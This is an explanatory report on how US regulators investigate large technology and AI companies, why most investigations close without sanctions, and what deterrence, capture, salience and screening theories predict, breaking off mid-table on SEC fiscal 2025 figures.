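# Why investigations of large technology companies in the United States seldom end in sanctions, and what this means for frontier AI companies

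## What an investigation is and the ways it can end

Several public bodies in the United States can investigate a large technology company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell their investors. The Department of Justice brings antitrust suits and criminal prosecutions, and each state's attorney general enforces that state's laws. These bodies have investigated Google, Facebook and many others, including, since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence such as OpenAI. Some investigations led to large fines or court orders. Others closed quietly, ended in a settlement with no admission of wrongdoing, or have stayed open for years.

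Critics tend to see the quiet endings as a failure of accountability and blame too few staff, political influence, short public attention or weak law. Many of the investigations may instead have rightly found nothing. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing something about who can end an investigation and how much outsiders see.

From here on, an investigation means an official inquiry into whether a company broke the law, before any charge or lawsuit. Being under investigation is not an accusation or a sanction. A sanction is a legally binding consequence, such as a fine, a court order, an award of damages or a criminal conviction.

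### One matter at the SEC

The SEC is the easiest agency to follow because it publishes its procedure in detail. Suppose a former employee of a listed software company reports that the company booked revenue it never earned.

A whistleblower's report gives SEC staff a lead. Whistleblowers have good reason to report, because they can claim 10% to 30% of the money when a case brings in more than $1 million. The SEC received over 12,300 of their tips in fiscal year 2022, according to *SEC Investigations* (2022), the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide for companies under scrutiny. Staff also work from news stories, trading data and referrals from other agencies. They don't need probable cause to start investigating, and the company cannot go to court to stop them.

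If the lead seems credible, staff open a preliminary inquiry, or "matter under inquiry". The SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026) sets a low bar for opening one because the purpose is to gather enough facts to judge whether a full investigation would be worthwhile. Staff can ask for documents at this stage but cannot compel anyone to hand them over. They should normally close the inquiry or convert it into an investigation within 60 days. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2019) reports that roughly 45% of the inquiries closed between 1992 and 2010 never became investigations.

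Before converting the inquiry into an investigation, staff ask whether the facts suggest fraud or other serious misconduct, whether the likely harm justifies the work, and whether the conduct is recent enough to sue over. To issue subpoenas, they also need a formal order of investigation, which the commissioners must approve. The order names the staff members who may demand documents and take testimony under oath. If our software company refuses to comply, the SEC can ask a federal court to force it. A formal order comes early and does not mean the SEC has found that anyone broke the law, though people who read about one in the news may mistake it for a charge.

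In the next, slower stage, staff read emails and accounts, interview employees, and wait for documents. Each senior manager keeps a list of five priority matters and reviews it every quarter, so an investigation can presumably lose staff time to a more urgent one without anybody deciding to drop it. The whole process took about three years on average for listed companies in the data that Blackburne and colleagues obtained.

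Once the staff think they have a case, they usually send the company a Wells notice, which lists the charges they expect to recommend and invites the company to respond. The company typically has four weeks to reply, in up to 40 pages or a video of up to 12 minutes, and can ask for a meeting with senior officials. Staff may skip the notice in an emergency, such as when a warning would give a fraudster time to move the money.

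The SEC's staff need the commissioners' approval to bring a case. They send a memorandum to the commissioners, of whom there are up to five, and the commissioners vote in a closed meeting or record their votes one by one. If they approve, the SEC sues in federal court or starts a proceeding before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside the agency. Often the company has already agreed to settle. Consequences can include financial penalties, repayment of illegal profits, and injunctions, which are court orders to stop a practice.

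A manager at the associate director level can approve closing the matter without a vote of the commissioners. SEC policy encourages staff to close an investigation as soon as they see that there was no violation or that they will not recommend a case. That decision depends on the strength of the evidence, the available staff, the age of the conduct, and whether another regulator or a private lawsuit could deal with it better. Once the matter is closed, the software company would normally get a termination letter.

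### The FTC, the Justice Department and the states

The FTC's main tool in consumer protection cases is the civil investigative demand. It resembles a subpoena but can also require the recipient to answer questions in writing (FTC, 2025). In competition cases, FTC staff can use either a subpoena or a civil investigative demand. A company that objects to a demand has at most 20 days to ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), both the petition and the ruling go on the public record, so a company that challenges a demand usually gives up confidentiality.

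When the FTC's commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law, they can bring an administrative case or go to federal court. A company that prefers to settle can sign a consent agreement without admitting liability. The FTC normally takes public comments for 30 days before it decides whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, each violation can bring a civil penalty.

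Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, without any law enforcement purpose. News reports may call such a study a probe, but it is not an investigation in the sense used here.

Unlike either commission, the Justice Department can prosecute a company for a crime. It can also defer a prosecution, which means that prosecutors hold back or suspend a charge while the company carries out agreed terms, often including a payment, and drop the charge at the end if the company has complied.

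State attorneys general issue civil investigative demands or subpoenas under state law, and they often work together on national matters. According to Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), an article by lawyers who advise companies, most of these coalitions begin among staff attorneys who compare notes on weekly calls. They form in response to a run of complaints, a whistleblower or a prominent news story. One office can then issue a subpoena for the whole group. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported such an investigation of OpenAI by 42 attorneys general in June 2026. According to Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general over safety* (2026), New York's attorney general sent the subpoena on behalf of the other states and asked for records on marketing, user retention, personal data, and safety policies for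 minors and older people.

### The endings, and which of them count as sanctions

| Ending | What happens | Sanction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed without action | The agency stops with no charge, suit or settlement | No |
| Withdrawn after a change of policy | New leadership drops a matter because it no longer wants to press that kind of case | No |
| Consent order | The company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing | Yes, even with no fine |
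| Deferred prosecution | Prosecutors hold off while the company meets agreed terms | Yes, if the terms bind the company to pay or to change its conduct |
| Judgment | A court or an administrative tribunal decides the case | Yes, if the company loses and must pay or change something; no if it wins |
| No public outcome | Nobody has announced an end | Not yet known |

A few of these classifications are judgment calls. This report counts consent orders because they are enforceable, and a company that breaks one can face penalties that it did not face before. Someone who thinks that only an admission or a trial amounts to accountability would exclude most of them and get a much lower count. State settlements also count only if they are enforceable, which rules out informal understandings. A consent decree qualifies because a court enters it and can punish the company for contempt if it disobeys.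 An "assurance of voluntary compliance", a signed promise to the attorney general, qualifies if the state can enforce it.

The last row covers unfinished investigations, which here means those that are publicly known to have begun but have no publicly known outcome. The agency may still be working on the case, or may have closed it privately years ago. Some of these cases may yet end in a sanction, so they should not be counted as failures. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. An investigation may also be officially open after the agency has won, because the SEC does not close a case until it has accounted for all the money the company owes.

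### Why so little of this is public

The SEC will neither confirm nor deny an investigation unless it brings charges. It says confidentiality makes investigations more effective and protects the people involved. The Department of Justice's *Confidentiality and Media Contacts Policy* has a similar rule, citing danger to witnesses, harm to the case and unfair damage to someone's reputation. Officials may make an exception to protect public safety or to reassure a community that someone is investigating. The FTC also generally keeps its investigations non-public, though it can confirm one that the company has announced, or disclose one when the commissioners think it is in the public interest. State rules vary a good deal because each state has its own public-records law.

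Companies often have no duty to disclose an investigation themselves. In 2016 a federal court in New York ruled that securities law did not require the film company Lions Gate to disclose an SEC investigation or even its Wells notices. Most companies seem to stay silent at first. In the sample that Blackburne and colleagues studied, 19% of investigations of listed companies became public at the outset and 44% by the end. The secrecy also hurts shareholders. The researchers found no unusual insider trading around the start of the average investigation, but they found a sharp rise in selling by corporate officers at firms that later had very bad outcomes, such as having to correct their accounts because of fraud.

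The public learns of investigations unevenly, through company filings, announcements by elected attorneys general, and leaks. The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI became public through a leak to The Washington Post, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the leak "disappointing" (Akin, *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI*, 2023).

This secrecy distorts any count of outcomes. A hidden investigation becomes public if it leads to charges but stays hidden if it is closed quietly, so a list of publicly known cases will tend to overstate how often investigations end in sanctions. Investigations that made headlines when they began can create the opposite error, because a case that ended with a private termination letter looks abandoned. Some official lists can't correct these errors. For example, the multistate database of the National Association of Attorneys General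 (NAAG) includes only matters that ended in a settlement or something comparable.

### What a closure proves

By the agencies' own account, the closing of an investigation shows very little about whether the company broke the law. Under a 1972 release that SEC staff still follow, a termination letter must "in no way be construed as indicating that the party has been exonerated". The FTC lists the extent of consumer harm, its own priorities and the best use of its resources among its reasons for closing a case. In a passage reproduced by CDIA (2021), a trade association for consumer-data companies, the FTC added that staff may close an investigation even when they are concerned that the company broke the law. The FTC also noted in *Closing Letters*, an archived notice, that opening an investigation does not establish guilt.

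Closure is some evidence that a company did not break the law, since weak evidence is one reason agencies close cases. How strong it is depends on how often agencies close cases against companies that did break the law. In an invented example, half of all investigated companies are guilty, and the agency closes 90% of its cases against innocent companies and 40% of its cases against guilty ones. A company whose case has closed then has a 31% chance of being guilty, down from 50%. If the agency instead closes 80% of its cases against guilty companies, the chance is 47%, and an outsider learns almost nothing from the closure.

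The real rates are hard to find out. SEC staff write a short memorandum on why they closed each investigation, but it is internal. FTC closing letters are public under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), though some describe the matter only in general terms. An FTC investigation can also go inactive without a closing letter. A company that has heard nothing in writing for twelve months no longer has to preserve documents for the investigation, even if nobody has told it that the matter is over. The FTC can still resume the matter at any time.

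### Regulation by delay

Companies also complain about investigations that never seem to end. Charles Cannon, a securities lawyer and former SEC enforcement counsel, calls this "regulation by delay" in *Regulation by Delay and the SEC’s Unfinished Wells Reform*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in June 2026. He means that the SEC leaves a matter open long after the Wells process has finished, neither suing nor closing it, while the company remains under suspicion. Lenders and insurers become wary, deals fall through, and key employees leave. A company may even give up a lawful product because it cannot tell what the agency intends. The commissioners don't have to vote to keep a matter open, and until the SEC files a complaint, the company has none to contest in court.

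Cannon thinks this can happen without bad faith. To close a case, a supervisor has to approve a decision that may look foolish later, and the staff lose the option to sue. Leaving it open has few drawbacks for them. He argues that the temptation to do so grows when the leadership changes, because staff can wait for commissioners who like the case better. He proposes a presumptive limit of perhaps 180 days after the company's Wells submission or meeting, by which time staff would have to recommend a case, close the matter, or get senior approval to continue.

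The argument about incentives is plausible, and the SEC's manual sets no deadline for a decision after a Wells submission. The evidence of harm is weaker. Cannon describes one investigation, into retirement accounts that hold precious metals, based on correspondence he reviewed, and he gives no count of similar cases. Blackburne and colleagues found that the median listed company under investigation had shares that trailed the market by 5.7% one year after the investigation opened and by 9.4% after two years. But most of those investigations were not public at the start, so much of the decline probably came from whatever trouble had drawn the SEC's attention, rather than from the stigma of being investigated. Lenders and insurers can ask a company privately whether it is under investigation, so the harm Cannon describes could be real without showing up in a study like this.

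If he is even partly right, a long-open investigation is ambiguous evidence about accountability. It may be letting a company that broke the law escape a sanction, or harming a company that did nothing wrong and that nobody has accused. The FTC has faced the same complaint. In 2017 its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, introduced reforms meant in part to close stale cases sooner. Six months later, according to LexBlog, the agency had credited the reforms with closing one investigation, which had reportedly begun six years earlier.

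## The explanations set out as theories, and what each predicts

Economists and political scientists developed most of the explanations for why investigations end without sanctions decades before anyone investigated Google or OpenAI. They were writing about street crime, railways, oil quotas and pollution, and few of them had company investigations in mind. Applying most of the theories to an FTC or SEC case therefore takes an extra step, which is often the weakest part of the argument. The theories also overlap a good deal, and nearly all of them fit a case that closes without sanctions, so it helps to ask which outcomes each one rules out.

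### Deterrence: when a sanction is too small to matter

The standard account of deterrence is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). It treats offenders as ordinary decision-makers who break the law when they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money for something else. The analysis covers white-collar crime and tax evasion as well as burglary, and extends easily to companies.

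Let G be the gain from an illegal practice, p the chance of a sanction and f its size. The company keeps G if it escapes and is left with G − f if it does not, so on average it expects:

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − f) = G − p × f

If a company cares only about average profit, the sanction deters it only when p × f is larger than G.

Suppose a practice earns $1 billion and the chance of a sanction is 20%. To deter the company, the fine must exceed $5 billion. A fine equal to the whole gain would leave an expected profit of $800 million. If the fine arrives six years after the profit and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, each dollar of the fine is worth only about 56 cents when the company makes its decision, so the fine must exceed $5 billion × 1.1⁶, or about $8.9 billion. Doubling the chance of a sanction would halve that figure. Cutting the wait to two years instead would reduce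 it to about $6.1 billion.

In this formula, p is the chance that a violation, rather than an investigation, ends in a sanction. If agencies investigate half of all violations and sanction 40% of the guilty companies they investigate, p is 20%. An agency's success rate in its investigations therefore can't be used as p without adjustment.

The arithmetic also assumes that the fine is the only cost. *Government Preferences, SEC's Enforcement Actions and Firms' Accounting Violations* (Heese, 2013) cites an estimate that companies facing SEC enforcement lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. At that ratio, a fine of about $590 million would be enough in the first version of the example. But those companies had misled the investors and lenders they depended on. People who use a search engine or social network with no close substitute have less power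 to punish the company that runs it, so the ratio is probably much lower for large technology companies.

Becker's condition predicts that if sanctions are too rare, small or late, companies will repeat profitable violations and budget for the fines. It does not explain why investigations end without sanctions. The theory would be hard to defend if companies routinely gave up such practices when the expected sanction was far below the gain, or if they did not change their conduct when a sanction became much more likely.

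Weak law fits into the same inequality, because a statute can cap f or allow no fine for a first violation, and courts can lower p by reading the statute narrowly. If weak law is the main reason investigations end without sanctions, agencies should often lose the cases they take to judgment. A long run of victories on similar facts would suggest that the law was strong enough and that something else had kept agencies from using it.

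### The constrained enforcer

According to this explanation, even an honest and determined agency may drop good cases because its staff could be doing more valuable work.

Suppose a trial against a large technology company would take 20 lawyers three years, with an even chance of a $1 billion penalty, so the expected penalty is $500 million. In the same time, those lawyers could bring 30 smaller cases and win 24 of them, at $10 million each, for a total of $240 million. An agency that wants the largest total in penalties should therefore accept any settlement above $260 million, because settling frees its lawyers to bring the smaller cases.

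The company can lower that figure. If it contests every demand for documents and doubles the work to 120 lawyer-years, the agency gives up $480 million by going to trial and should accept any settlement above $20 million. If the company resists a little more, the agency should drop the case. The evidence against the company is as good as it was at the start, and nobody has been bribed or persuaded.

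Real agencies do not simply add up penalties, and a famous win may deter other companies, but the explanation still makes fairly clear predictions. Companies that are expensive to fight should get better terms than cheaper opponents for the same conduct. A sudden increase in work should lead an agency to close or settle unrelated matters, and more staff should lead to more sanctions. If an agency's budget grew sharply and it kept closing strong cases at the old rate, the explanation would look wrong.

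Scarcity and influence can be hard to separate, because politicians decide how constrained an agency is. An industry could get a timid enforcer just by keeping the agency's budget small. Heese makes a related argument that the SEC has reason to go easy on companies that support many jobs, whether or not those companies lobby, because it depends on elected politicians for its money and its commissioners. Heese's finding that labour-intensive firms face fewer enforcement actions fits that argument.

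### Capture, and why the losers stay at home

Discussions of regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the industry it regulates, usually go back to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

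Stigler argues that an industry can use the state's power to coerce to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitutes for its product or keep prices high. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits were higher where the average rail journey was longer and trucks threatened the railways less.

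Voters put up with this because they vote rarely and on every issue at once. By Stigler's figures, oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, yet hardly any voter had reason to study them. If a politician refuses favours to ten industries, all ten have a reason to work for a more obliging successor, while most people who gain from the refusal never hear of it. In return for favours, industries give the party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or legal business for a congressman's firm.

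The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for why the many losers don't organize. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that rational members of a large group will not work for a shared interest unless someone compels them or rewards them individually. Small groups may manage some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for them. ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's view of producer groups to Olson.

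Suppose a practice costs 100 million users $10 each and earns a company $1 billion. A $5 million campaign to stop it would be a bargain for the users as a group. But each user has little reason to contribute, because a $20 donation is more than the practice cost them, and they would benefit just as much from a successful campaign if they gave nothing. The company has the whole $1 billion at stake and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone to defend it.

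A public agency is one way around this problem, since taxpayers have to fund it and it can sue on behalf of people who would never sue over $10. Anyone who uses capture to explain why an investigation closed quietly therefore has to show that the same imbalance returns inside the agency. Officials may depend on politicians who depend on the industry, or hope to work for the companies later. This step matters a lot because Stigler was explaining rules that industries wanted, and no technology company lobbied to be investigated.

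The losers are also sometimes concentrated. Stigler found that states with many livestock relative to their rural population were slower to license veterinarians, whose customers there were farmers with a clear reason to resist licensing. By the same logic, a rival company that loses $100 million to an unfair practice has good reason to complain and supply evidence. Antitrust cases with corporate victims should therefore get further than privacy cases in which each user loses a few dollars. If the two kinds of case end in sanctions equally often when the evidence is equally good, Olson's logic probably explains little at the enforcement stage.

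The original evidence for capture was thin. Over half of the coefficients in Stigler's study of occupational licensing were not statistically significant, and Stigler admits in the article that the results are not robust. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The theory is also hard to disprove, because it treats harsh regulation as an exception that the same political forces can explain. If an agency fines Google, for example, a defender of the theory can always say that Google's rivals had more political influence.

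Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, offered a more moderate version in 1976, in which politicians seek support from both the industry and its customers. They favour the industry only until a further favour would lose them as much support from customers as it gained from the industry, so the industry gets much of what it wants but seldom all of it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a later restatement in which even useful safety rules can favour large firms, because established drug companies can bear the cost of approval more easily than small innovators can. Investigations presumably have a similar effect, since a company with hundreds of lawyers can withstand an inquiry that would ruin a start-up.

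The capture theory can be tested by comparing companies with equally strong evidence against them. Those with more political influence should be treated more leniently, and most leniently when their allies are in office. The theory also predicts that commissioners will sometimes overrule staff who want to sue. It would be weakened if companies with no connections were treated just as leniently, or if governments regularly sued their own large donors.

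### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper puts less weight on money. The main claim of *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. The claim comes from *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. The study attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

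The process can be innocent. When a technical question comes up that few voters care about, legislators turn to the people who understand it, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Governments refer the question to expert committees that include managers or their appointees. Reporters also value business people for their expertise and quotes. Once the public starts to care, deferring to companies becomes risky for politicians, and these advantages lose much of their value. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of accounting firms, whose conflicts of interest drew little public attention until the energy company Enron collapsed.

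Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that public attention is limited, so voters can discipline a government on only a few issues at once. News coverage strongly influences which ones.

Culpepper was explaining how governments make rules, but the theory carries over fairly well to investigations, because confidentiality keeps them largely quiet. The company's lawyers can meet senior officials while the public does not know what evidence the agency's staff have. The agency may also need the company's engineers to explain how a product works. A case that makes the front page when it opens can easily be decided a few years later, when few people are following it.

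If this theory is right, companies should do worse in cases that stay in the news until the decision, and their donations should matter little once researchers hold public attention constant. A weak settlement at the height of public anger would count against the theory, as would heavy sanctions in cases that had drawn little public attention. A simple correlation between coverage and sanctions would prove little, because serious violations attract reporters. To test the theory, researchers need an event that changes the coverage without changing the facts of the case, such as a large unrelated story that crowds the case out of the news.

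Some businesses keep their power even when the public is paying attention. Culpepper describes how Hungary's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept its bargains with German carmakers, whose factories Hungary needed for growth. A government that thinks it needs a company's investment might spare that company in full public view. Culpepper also notes that individual companies, above all the technology giants, have become more important political actors than business associations, and political scientists understand less about how single firms use their influence.

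### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described how public concern fades in a 1972 article about the environment, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. The cycle has five stages:

1. **The pre-problem stage.** A bad situation exists and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are once people take an interest.
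2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after a dramatic event, the public notices the problem and expects a quick solution. Politicians feel pressure to promise one.
3. **Realizing the cost of significant progress.** People learn that a real solution would be expensive, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but their owners want to keep driving.
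4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it threatens them, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering stage two.
5. **The post-problem stage.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Institutions and programmes that began during the peak almost always survive and often have some effect.

In Downs's account, people lose interest largely because they discover, in the third stage, what they would have to give up for a solution. People often shorten the account to "the news moves on", which leaves out this stage. A graph of falling news coverage doesn't show that this discovery happened.

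Downs thought the cycle applied to problems with three features. A minority, usually less than 15% of the population, suffers from the problem more than most people do. The arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Complaints about technology companies fit the second feature well, because very many people enjoy free services that run on their personal data. The complaints fit the first less well, since nearly every user gives up data but only a few suffer harm they can see.

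The theory explains why voters lose interest, but to explain why a case is closed it must also assume that agencies put less effort into a matter when voters care less. The fifth stage gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The FTC and SEC are the sort of institutions that outlast public interest, and their lawyers may go on reading documents long after reporters have stopped covering the case. Their work is also slow, which gives the public plenty of time to lose interest.

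The cycle predicts that many investigations will open near the peak of public concern, and that those that outlast it will end more leniently. Full-strength sanctions imposed years later would count against this. But the theory is hard to refute outright, because Downs let the length of each stage vary from issue to issue. A researcher who sees no decline in concern can always say that it has not started yet.

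### Focusing events

A scandal can also do lasting damage to a company's political position. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that puts a problem on the public agenda. The idea comes mainly from John Kingdon, who in 1984 counted crises, disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience as focusing events. In 1998 Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, fairly uncommon events that harm a particular area or community and become known to officials and the public at the same time.

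Corporate scandals often fail the last of those tests, since insiders may know about the misconduct for years. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops that test, along with the requirement that the harm be concentrated. Its main case is the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the public learned that the political consultancy had exploited Facebook users' data.

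On this theory, a scandal can change what voters want and how much they care about it. The second effect may matter more, because a politician has little reason to annoy a powerful company if most people favour tougher rules but few would change their vote over it. A scandal also brings outsiders into a dispute that lobbyists and officials had kept to themselves, and the company can no longer control how people talk about it. Culpepper and colleagues report an experiment in four countries in which reading about the Facebook scandal raised support for regulation and made the issue seem more important.

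Focusing-event theory and the issue-attention cycle both describe processes that can begin with a dramatic event, so evidence from the first few months can't distinguish the two. Downs expected interest to fade later while the problem remained largely unresolved. Under focusing-event theory, a scandal can instead break a political deadlock and lead to a new law or a binding order. Culpepper and colleagues point to California's privacy law and two major European laws on digital companies as signs that some governments have taken on the industry since 2018. The timing of these laws fits focusing-event theory, but they had other causes too.

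Applied to investigations, the theory predicts that cases tied to a scandal will end in sanctions more often than similar cases without one. New investigations are weak evidence for it, since an agency under pressure can open one with little effort. If investigations rose after scandals but sanctions did not, the theory would be wrong about the outcome that matters for accountability. A fair test would also have to include misconduct that never became a scandal. Reporters ignore a lot of misconduct, particularly when the news is crowded, and a researcher who studies only famous scandals will overestimate their effect.

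### The benign explanation

The preceding explanations are unnecessary if most investigations should end without a sanction. When investigations take few resources and missed violations do serious harm, a good agency will open many investigations that find nothing.

Suppose an investigation costs $2 million and catching a violation is worth $40 million to the public. An agency should then investigate any lead with more than a 5% chance of revealing a violation. If the chances for these leads are spread evenly from 5% to 45%, they average 25%, and the agency will rightly close about three in four investigations without finding a violation. It could raise its success rate above 40% by pursuing only the strongest leads, but it would then miss many violations that were worth looking for. A very high success rate can therefore be a sign that an agency is investigating too little.

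Some guilty companies should escape as well. Becker asked how many offenders should go unpunished, and answered by adding up what crime and enforcement cost society:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

Here L is the total loss, O the number of offences, D the net harm they do, and C the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishment to society as a whole, which is large for prison but close to zero for fines, because somebody else receives the money. A higher p prevents some offences but makes enforcement more expensive. Catching one more offender normally starts to cost more than it saves well before p reaches 100%.

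This is a reasonable defence of a low sanction rate, but only if the sanctions are large. Since fines cost society little and investigations cost a lot, the cheapest policy against offenders who don't mind risk is to punish rarely and very heavily. Becker noted limits to this; for example, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too harsh. But if agencies seldom sanction companies and the fines are also small compared with the gains, enforcement costs alone cannot justify the result, and anyone defending it has to argue that most of the companies did nothing wrong.

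If agencies are screening leads sensibly, as this theory claims, they should close most of the empty ones early, before putting much work into them, and succeed far more often in the cases they keep. Companies they cleared should seldom turn out later to have broken the law. The SEC closes nearly half of its preliminary inquiries before they become investigations, which fits the theory. A matter that stays open for five years fits it less well, although some evidence is complicated enough to take that long. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a case that an agency closed for reasons unrelated to the merits after its staff had recommended a lawsuit, on good evidence, in an internal memorandum. A court ruling against the same company, on the same facts and under similar law, would also count against it.

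The benign explanation can also be true of most cases but not the important ones. Of 100 investigations, an agency might rightly close 70, wrongly close 10 because the companies were too expensive or too well connected to fight, and impose sanctions in the other 20. No one could identify those 10 from the 20% sanction rate alone. Researchers would need to compare similar cases or see records of what staff thought before the cases closed.

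### Predictions side by side

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that could tell it from its rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions too small, rare or late to deter | Companies repeat profitable violations and pay the fines | Whether conduct changes when the expected sanction rises above the gain |
| Weak law | Agencies lose in court, or drop cases because they expect to lose | Results at judgment, and outcomes for the same conduct under a stricter law |
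| Constrained enforcer | Costly opponents get better terms, and busy agencies close more cases | Whether outcomes change when budgets or workloads change for reasons unrelated to the cases |
| Capture | Influential companies get leniency even when the evidence is strong | Commissioners overruling staff, or outcomes that change with a company's political allies |
| Concentrated gains and diffuse losses | Cases with a few large victims go further than cases with millions of small ones | Privacy and antitrust cases of similar strength against the same company |
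| Quiet politics | Companies do better when few people are watching the decision | Outcomes when unrelated news crowds out coverage, with donations held constant |
| Issue-attention cycle | Cases that outlive public concern end more softly | Late sanctions compared with early ones in similar cases, and signs that people lost interest because of the cost |
| Focusing events | Scandals lead to more sanctions and lasting rules, as well as more investigations | Sanctions several years after a scandal, compared with similar misconduct that got little coverage |
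| Benign screening | Most closures come early, and cleared companies seldom prove guilty | Staff memoranda, and later findings by courts or other regulators on the same facts |

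## Official records: how many investigations end in a sanction

The most complete answer comes from confidential SEC records on financial fraud. *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2021) examines the fraud investigations of listed companies that the agency opened between 2002 and 2005, including those it closed privately. An earlier draft of the paper covered 618 investigations at 587 companies, and only 25% of the investigations led to enforcement actions, according to Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019).

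Other official figures are less complete. The SEC has released records of far more investigations, but without their outcomes. It has also given a count of closures for 2025, from which it is easy to calculate a misleading rate.

### Three in four without charges

Solomon and Soltes selected investigations by when they began and then checked how each one ended, so their sample includes cases that closed without publicity as well as famous ones. They got the records through freedom of information requests, as Benefits Canada reported. According to Blackburne and colleagues' account of the study, only 54% of the firms disclosed the investigation, and half of those took more than two months to do so. A list drawn from news reports and company filings would therefore have missed nearly half of the firms.

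The share of companies sanctioned was probably below 25%. The draft seems to have counted SEC action against either a firm or its managers as enforcement, so a suit against only a finance chief would qualify. The SEC can also lose an enforcement action in court. These were accounting cases from the years just after Enron's collapse, so the rate may not apply to privacy or competition cases against technology companies.

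The rate alone also doesn't show whether the SEC was too lenient, because the SEC closed both cases in which it found no wrongdoing and cases it thought it could not win. An older page on its website said that secrecy protects reputations "if we find no wrongdoing or decide we cannot bring a successful action". A later version of the page mentions only cases in which the SEC finds no wrongdoing.

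### What disclosure costs an uncharged company

The published study's main finding is that, among companies that faced no charges, those that had told investors about the investigation underperformed those that had not by 11.7% over the following year. Disclosure was also associated with more shareholder lawsuits. Chief executives who disclosed an investigation were about 14 percentage points more likely to leave by the end of the next year, according to Benefits Canada.

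Solomon and Soltes think investors punish companies for disclosing investigations. That may be right, but the companies chose whether to disclose, and those with worse problems may have felt more obliged to. Soltes also suggested that an investigation distracts managers from running the business. Distraction would also hurt companies that didn't disclose, so it can't easily explain a gap between the two groups.

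If disclosure caused most of the loss, an investigation can be very expensive for a company that never faces a sanction. A loss of 11.7% would be $1.17 billion for a company worth $10 billion. By comparison, all the SEC's settlements with listed companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025 totaled $808 million, according to NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* (2025). But the loss is a poor deterrent, because it falls on innocent companies as well as guilty ones, and a company can avoid much of it by not disclosing the investigation. This gives managers a good reason to stay silent, which makes public lists of investigations even less complete.

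### 12,861 investigations without outcomes

Blackburne and colleagues obtained a much larger set of SEC records, which lists 12,861 formal investigations that the agency closed between January 2000 and August 2017. Most concerned individuals, brokers and other unlisted targets. The 3,948 investigations of listed companies took about three years on average, and fewer than half became public before they closed. The SEC declined to release the outcomes, the subject of each investigation or the dates of any Wells notices, so the records don't show how many ended in a sanction.

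In an average year, about 10% of listed firms were under investigation, while enforcement actions typically affect less than 1% of firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year). These figures don't establish that fewer than one in ten investigations leads to an action, because a company investigated for three years is counted in the first figure each year, while the action that follows may be counted only once in the second.

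A better comparison uses the number of investigations, which was 3,948 across 87,122 firm-years, or about 4.5 per 100 firm-years. If there was less than one enforcement action per 100 firm-years, at most about 22% of investigations led to one. This bound is rough because the enforcement figure comes from other studies, which may not count the same kinds of cases. Still, it is close to the 25% for fraud investigations.

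The SEC investigated large companies more often than small ones. The largest tenth of listed companies accounted for 20% of investigations and the smallest tenth for 6%, and the share rose steadily with size. This is some evidence against the simplest version of regulatory capture, in which the agency avoids investigating big companies. But big companies also have more business to investigate, and their influence could still matter later, when the SEC decides whether to sue.

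### Why 1,095 out of 1,551 is not a closure rate

The SEC reported 456 enforcement actions for fiscal 2025, which ended that September, and 1,095 matters that it had closed without one. It had never disclosed the number of closures before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). Closures made up 71% of the combined total of 1,551. This is close to the 75% from Solomon and Soltes, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

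One problem is that many of the 456 actions were not the result of a full investigation. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), lawyers at Sidley Austin, give this breakdown:

| Fiscal year | Standalone actions | Follow-on proceedings | Delinquent filings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
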